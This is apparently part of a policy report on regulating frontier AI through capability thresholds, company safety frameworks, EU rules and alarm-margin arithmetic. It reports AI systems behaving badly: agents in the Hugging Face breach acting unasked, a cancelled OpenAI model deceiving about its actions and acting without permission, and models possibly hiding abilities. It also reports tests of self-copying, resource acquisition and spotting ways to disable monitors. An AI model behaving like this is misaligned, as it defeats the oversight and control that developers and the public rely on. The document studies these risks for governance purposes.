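Even a 1-point shift could matter in the referendum from the earlier example, where 1% of all voters had to switch. If opinions turned into votes one for one, a chatbot that the whole country used for eight weeks could switch that many. A chatbot that reached a tenth of voters would move the total by only a tenth of a point. Covert campaigns are therefore mainly a danger from companies that already have a very large audience, or from anyone who can secretly change what those companies' chatbots say. A smaller group would do better with open persuasion, but it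 would first have to get people's attention. Most people close the door on a canvasser, and experiments avoid this problem because their participants have agreed to take part.

The finding about donations suggests that AI could also do harm without persuading a majority or changing an election. A system that raises money three times as well as professionals could pay for computers or human helpers, or defraud people.

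### Planning and acquiring resources

To test long-range planning directly, testers would give a system money and freedom for months and see what it achieved. Such a test would be slow, and a system that did well might be hard to stop. Testers therefore measure parts of the ability and guess at the rest.

METR's time horizons cover the part that involves staying organised. But even a 27-hour horizon is shorter than a working week, and an AI building up a company or a criminal network would have to cope with rivals and shortages for years.

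The UK AI Security Institute tested the acquisition of resources more directly. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025) divides the job of surviving without human help into 86 tasks. A model had to obtain money and computing power, copy the files that make it work, start new copies elsewhere and keep them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task. It could rent computers from cloud companies, but the models struggled with identity checks and with set-ups that had to keep running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour, so these results give only a minimum for current systems.

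In its August report, Anthropic assesses whether its models could carry out a plan in secret. One of the eight routes to disaster it examines is a model copying itself out of the company and operating on its own. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to succeed, mainly because its models are bad at disguising what they do and at reasoning without writing their thoughts down. When it asked several models to guess the worst weaknesses in the system that monitors them, they did not mention some simple ways of switching it off.

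These tests share a serious flaw: a model that was good at hiding things could also hide that skill. For example, it might not say that it had spotted the off switch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks current models probably don't have them, but he isn't convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from escaping.

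The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence from outside a test. A group of agents worked together on something nobody had asked them to do, and they didn't need a long plan to do it. METR has since investigated how they reasoned and collaborated. Amodei warns that more capable systems behaving the same way could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers, which would give them resources and time.

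Nobody knows whether the best systems plan better than experts, because there is no agreed test and no human baseline. Founders and generals carry out their plans over years, mostly only once or twice, and luck plays a large part in the results.

### Two rankings

The table's first ranking is by the strength of the evidence about what current systems can do, based on how directly testers have measured the ability and whether outsiders can check the results. The second is by the worst harm the ability could plausibly cause, giving more weight to harm that people can't undo. A rank of 1 means the strongest evidence or the greatest harm.

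| Ability | Strength of evidence | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 1 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 2 | 5 |
| AI research | 3 | 1 |
| Biology | 4 | 2 |
| Planning and acquiring resources | 5 | 3 |

The evidence is strongest for finding software flaws, because thousands of real ones are on record. Persuasion ranks second, with only a few randomised experiments against expert opponents. AI research ranks third. METR had more data on it than anyone has on the other four abilities, but the public can see only a small part of that data, and it comes from one company. I would probably rank AI research second if I had METR's full report.

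The ranking by harm is less certain. AI research comes first because it could produce all the other abilities, and biology is second because an epidemic can kill millions of people and can't be undone. Planning does little damage by itself, but it can turn a break-in or a persuasive conversation into a campaign. Someone who fears a loss of human control more than a pandemic has reason to rank planning second.

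Of the candidate abilities, hacking and persuasion have the best evidence and the least harmful worst cases. They are easier to test partly because an experiment that goes wrong does limited damage. Testers avoid the most dangerous parts of biology and planning out of caution, so a reassuring result in those areas should count for less than it would for hacking.

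## Turning measurements into stages and thresholds

A staged regime has to turn this uneven evidence into definite duties. It must specify what to measure, who measures it, what level begins a new stage, what the developer must do at that stage, and the rule for leaving it. A law that only required strong safeguards for "dangerous models" would provide no way to tell when the requirement applied.

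### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels for each tracked ability: High, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, at which it could open new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. OpenAI does the testing itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

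In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused work on the model, along with about two weeks of reinforcement learning, and required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring checks every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards.

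The threshold did require safeguards, but late, because a stage that begins when the developer recognises an ability offers no protection before then. Constantin reports that the model that had broken into Hugging Face in July was running without this monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated it.

Each stage also needs a rule for when it ends. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it hasn't made enough progress by January. This is the right form for an exit rule because the delay has a minimum length but its end depends on evidence. However, Anthropic alone judges whether the progress is sufficient.

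### What companies require of themselves

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced much of this with Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models and with roadmaps that set detailed safety goals. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it, so pausing is now largely a choice. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of the reports and to approve the reviewers.

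OpenAI has moved towards safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power already use to show that a risk is acceptably low. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misbehaviour by models. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a distant goal, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity not found in aircraft.

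By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and divided a model's life into research in sealed environments, use by staff, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Wider access triggers the review whatever the model's test scores, so it takes place even if the tests have missed an ability. During research OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it needs more evidence of good behaviour as the model gains access to the outside world.

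These reviews can stop a release. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision didn't involve a capability threshold, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision normal business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. A stronger test of these reviews would be a model that customers wanted and only the safety staff opposed.

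Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its framework also includes early-warning tests with a lower alert threshold, meant to trigger if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Flynn and colleagues explain that a model at a critical level needs a safety case review before external release, and that Google has extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

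METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies. Shared elements include conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, and an intention to elicit a model's full capability. The numbers they set vary far more. In nearly all of the policies, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether it has crossed a threshold.

Outside measurement of AI models is growing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to OpenAI's unreleased models, code and training data. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. All four work under agreements with the company they assess, and none can block a release.

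### The European code

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If the developer doesn't contest this, it must assess and reduce the risks. It can show that it has done so by following the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

Computing power therefore determines only who has to be examined, and the code's later steps depend on tested ability. The code covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, developers define their own tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that their models haven't reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. They normally have to bring in independent evaluators. If a risk isn't acceptable, they can't go ahead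 until they have reduced it.

The code also requires a safety margin that allows for abilities that grow after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full capability, and safeguards that work less well than expected. It doesn't specify the size of the margin, so a developer could meet the requirement with a small one and a good explanation. The strength of the requirement therefore depends heavily on how strictly the Commission judges these explanations. The act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

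California's law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's own thresholds don't depend on computing power.

### Proposals with firmer limits

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The proposal doesn't set a level for any threshold or settle who would enforce them.

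The same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), one would let the authorities block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing. Amodei rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would still require someone to define "too powerful".

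Aguirre's tiers combine three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) with computing power. A system that is weak in all three properties faces no requirements. One that is strong in a single property may need a safety case before use, depending on the risk. If it is strong in two, the developer must register the training and pass independent audits before release. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve a safety plan before training starts, and release requires a much stronger safety case that covers control, security and a way to shut the system down. Any system that takes more than 10²⁷ operations to train, or runs at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, is prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap.

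The two limits are roughly consistent. A computer running at 10²⁰ operations per second would take 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days, to perform 10²⁷ operations. Reaching that speed would require around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at their full theoretical speed. In real training runs, chips reach perhaps 40% of their theoretical speed, so the same chips would take over nine months.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, defines its phases by what the world has achieved. In the first phase, governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, partly by banning AI that improves AI and licensing large training runs. In the second, they build international institutions stable enough to keep the ban in place. In the third, scientists develop advanced AI under human control, using a mature science of measuring intelligence. The plan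 has to rely on cruder measurements for the first 20 years, while scientists learn how to make the hardest ones.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, have drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Inspectors would track AI chips, and clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations easier to hide. People could keep using existing AI.

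| Design | What sets off a stage | Who measures | What becomes due |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | High or Critical ability | The company | Safeguards before release, or during development too |
| EU code | 10²⁵ operations, then the developer's own risk tiers | The developer, normally with outsiders | Risk assessment, and no release if the risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI's November proposal | General capability | Left open | Evidence of safeguards before each step |
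| Aguirre's tiers | Autonomy, generality and intelligence, with a computing cap | National authorities | From nothing to prohibition |
| MIRI researchers' agreement | 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | International inspectors | Monitoring, then prohibition |

### What should set off a stage

The best argument for basing thresholds on tested ability is that developers can learn from the test results which safeguards to use. But this works only for dangers that somebody has thought of and knows how to test for.

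A general measure might detect an ability that no list includes, which matters most to those who think general capability is itself the hazard. OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four on average, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers can measure it throughout training, well before a model is ready for a hacking or biology test.

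Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also measured its published values on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. A regulator could solve part of this by testing models on a secret collection of recent text and scoring their predictions per character, since companies split text into pieces of different sizes. That test would still miss whatever a model gains after its initial training.

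Inspectors can verify computing power without testing what a system can do. For an ordinary language model, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 80 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁶ operations, just under Aguirre's limit. The developer knows this total before training starts. Inspectors can compare it with the number of chips and the electricity those chips use, and a model can't change the total by deliberately performing badly on tests.

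A computing limit weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. After three years, a developer could train a system within a limit of 10²⁷ that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁸ at the start. If AI made methods improve three times as fast, as Cotra's arithmetic suggests may be happening at Anthropic, this would take one year. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and lower it faster as AI research sped up. To know by how much, it would need the capability measurements that the limit was supposed to replace.

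The MIRI researchers' proposed ban on research is meant to slow this erosion, but ideas are much harder to inspect than data centres. A training limit also doesn't restrict how many copies will run or how long they will think, which is why Aguirre proposes capping running speed as well. Computing power works best as a way to pick out the models that need examination, which is how the EU uses it, or as a hard cap in an emergency.

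Observed effects, such as break-ins or a measured speed-up in research, are the only triggers that don't depend on a test resembling real life. But they come late, and the dispute over Anthropic's research-speed threshold shows how long people can argue about an effect already under way. A regime should treat an incident as a reason to move up a stage immediately, but the absence of incidents is a poor reason to move down.

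The expected size of a harm can also be a trigger. A confidential draft law from Anthropic would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Such a threshold also needs to specify how likely the harm must be, because almost any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to a billion-dollar loss.

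*How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of a ceiling of roughly 1% existential risk per company per month, as estimated by independent assessors. The group considers a risk ceiling the best trigger in principle, because it rewards a company for choosing a safer design as well as for slowing down, but admits that 1% is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that per hour. With three companies at the ceiling, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The figure also looks more precise than it is, because there is no record of past catastrophes to check the assessors' estimates against.

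AI Futures Project also proposes triggers that need hardly any measurement of capability. Companies might have to devote 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The drawback of fixed shares is that most of the delay comes early, when models are weaker and delay is worth less.

Alternatively, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by a factor of nearly six in nine months. They grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, and by about 1.1 in the 14 days that Anthropic has chosen for itself. An auditor can check a model's age from records, but has to decide which uses count as AI research.

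AI research is a good place to start with rules like this, because people with different interests have already found some common ground on it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports a two-day workshop at which 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and government broadly agreed on two thresholds and four recommendations.

### How early the alarm has to go off

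A limit is the level that a system must not reach without safeguards. The alarm, the reading at which work on the safeguards has to start, must be lower, because capability keeps growing in the meantime. If capability doubles every D months and the safeguards take T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D). If the test may also read too low by a factor of e, the highest safe alarm is

alarm = limit / (e × 2^(T/D))

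If capability doubles every 3.6 months and safeguards take six months to put in place, capability grows about 3.2 times before they are ready, so the alarm must be set below a third of the limit. If the test could also underestimate capability by a factor of two, the alarm must be set below a sixth of the limit.

Suppose a regulator required certain protections for running any system with a time horizon above 160 hours, about a working month. The limit is invented, but the table shows the circumstances in which a system would exceed it.

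| Circumstances | Growth before safeguards are ready | Possible error in the test | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month wait, exact test | 3.2 times | none | 50 hours |
| Six-month wait | 3.2 times | 2 times | 25 hours |
| Six-month wait, with four months between tests | 6.9 times | 2 times | 12 hours |
| Six-month wait, but capability doubles every 2.5 months | 5.3 times | 2 times | 15 hours |
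| Safeguards nearly ready, one-month wait | 1.2 times | 2 times | 66 hours |
| Capability stops growing at the alarm | none | 2 times | 80 hours |

METR's November measurement of up to 27 hours would already have set off the alarm in the second row. The third row also applies if outsiders test only public models and the developer has an unreleased model that is four months ahead.

Preparing safeguards in advance helps more than perfecting the test. An exact test raises the alarm threshold from 25 hours to 50, while having the safeguards almost ready raises it to 66. A rule that stops further training when the alarm goes off is better still, though a finished model can still gain ability from better tools and instructions. On a scale like the ECI, where progress adds points instead of multiplying, the regulator subtracts the margin from the limit. At 14 points a year, six months of progress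 adds 7 points, so with a measurement error of 3 points, the alarm threshold would be 10 points below the limit.

Companies have found such margins hard to apply. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold buffer for scaling up its models. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as choosing the best of several attempts. In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. At today's rate of progress, those extra three months would require lowering the alarm threshold by a factor of 1.8.

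The formula also implies that no alarm can work if safeguards take too long to build. If they take three years, capability doubles ten times in that period, growing about a thousandfold, so the alarm would have to be set at a thousandth of the limit. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks it would probably also require an international agreement. If he is right about the time, testing more often won't be enough, and the regime has to slow capability growth itself. Amodei seems to expect that the right choices can get the risk low without waiting so long, so the two disagree mainly about T.

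### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold can stop a safe system or pass a dangerous one. Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 systems are dangerous, and a threshold stops 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It stops nine dangerous systems and passes one, but it also stops 99 safe ones, so more than 90% of the systems it stops are safe.

The test could still be worth having. If each mistaken stop costs $1 billion and each dangerous system that gets through causes $100 billion of damage, the mistaken stops cost $99 billion in total and the test prevents $900 billion of damage. Most of the stops under a good threshold may therefore be mistaken, and critics will have many real examples to cite. Developers notice every unnecessary stop, but a dangerous system that passes the test looks like a success until it causes harm.

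Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if the disasters it prevents would cost more than the extra mistaken stops. Suppose a lower threshold caught 98% of the dangerous systems but flagged 30% of the safe ones. It would cause 198 more mistaken stops, at a cost of $198 billion, and prevent an average of 0.8 disasters. That is worthwhile if a disaster costs more than about $250 billion, but not if it costs $100 billion. The threshold for biological weapons should therefore be lower than the one for ordinary fraud, even if the tests are equally accurate.

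Regulators can reduce the harm from both errors by having the first alarm trigger a closer study instead of a stop. A cheap test can flag many systems, and only those that fail the closer study lose permission. The study has to be quick, and risky training has to wait until it ends. Otherwise the time it takes adds to T.

### Who has to prove what

Often the evidence won't show whether a system has crossed a threshold. A developer then gains from vague tests if the regulator has to prove that the system is dangerous. Requiring the developer to prove safety instead gives it a reason to pay for better tests, because vague ones would hold it back.

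Companies have sometimes taken precautions against a dangerous capability without first establishing that a model has it. In December 2025 OpenAI began planning as though each new model could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). Two months later Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage, much as if the model had crossed the threshold. Publishing a report is a modest precaution, and it is less clear that a company would presume the worst if that meant giving up a release.

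The main objection is that nobody can prove a superhuman system safe, so the burden of proof amounts to a ban. Small companies may also be unable to afford a proof that large ones can. And the reasoning in a safety case can be wrong even when every test in it is sound. A developer might argue that the system lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop the system from using it, or that the system wouldn't try. Once systems are superhuman, the first argument fails for more and more abilities, and the others depend on seeing what the system is doing. This is why OpenAI wants to base its first threshold on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

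A workable compromise is to require more evidence for steps that are harder to reverse. Running a model in a sealed, monitored environment would need less evidence than giving staff access to it, and staff access would need less than publishing its files, which can't be undone. The developer should bear the burden of proof at every step, because it holds the evidence and earns the profit. To keep this from favouring rich companies, the state could pay for the tests that all developers need. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability, and supports California bills on independent assessment and standards for AI auditors.

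### Thresholds that move when someone reaches them

Critics of company frameworks object that companies change their thresholds when models get near them. Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause with a more flexible policy in the same month that it found it hard to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework while it was deciding whether Astra was Critical. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI's framework also lets it loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk doesn't rise.

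Some of these changes were reasonable. People wrote the first thresholds before they knew what the danger would look like, and keeping a badly worded threshold just because it came first makes no sense. Most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023. Some changes made the rules stricter or clearer. In March 2025 Anthropic added a weapons threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes, and split its AI research threshold in two. OpenAI did declare Astra Critical under the old framework, regardless of the rewrite.

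Still, when a company benefits from changing its own thresholds, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or relaxing its standards. Competition makes relaxing them more tempting. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and cites its pause in September as an example. Common rules would remove that excuse, though governments that fear falling behind another country could relax thresholds for the same reason.

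A regime can allow corrections to its thresholds and still make them hard to loosen. Stricter rules could take effect at once, while looser ones would need published reasons, approval from a body that doesn't build AI, and a waiting period of several months. No change should apply to a model that has already set off an alarm. For at least a year after any revision, the developer should also report what the old threshold would have required, to show which models passed only because the threshold changed.
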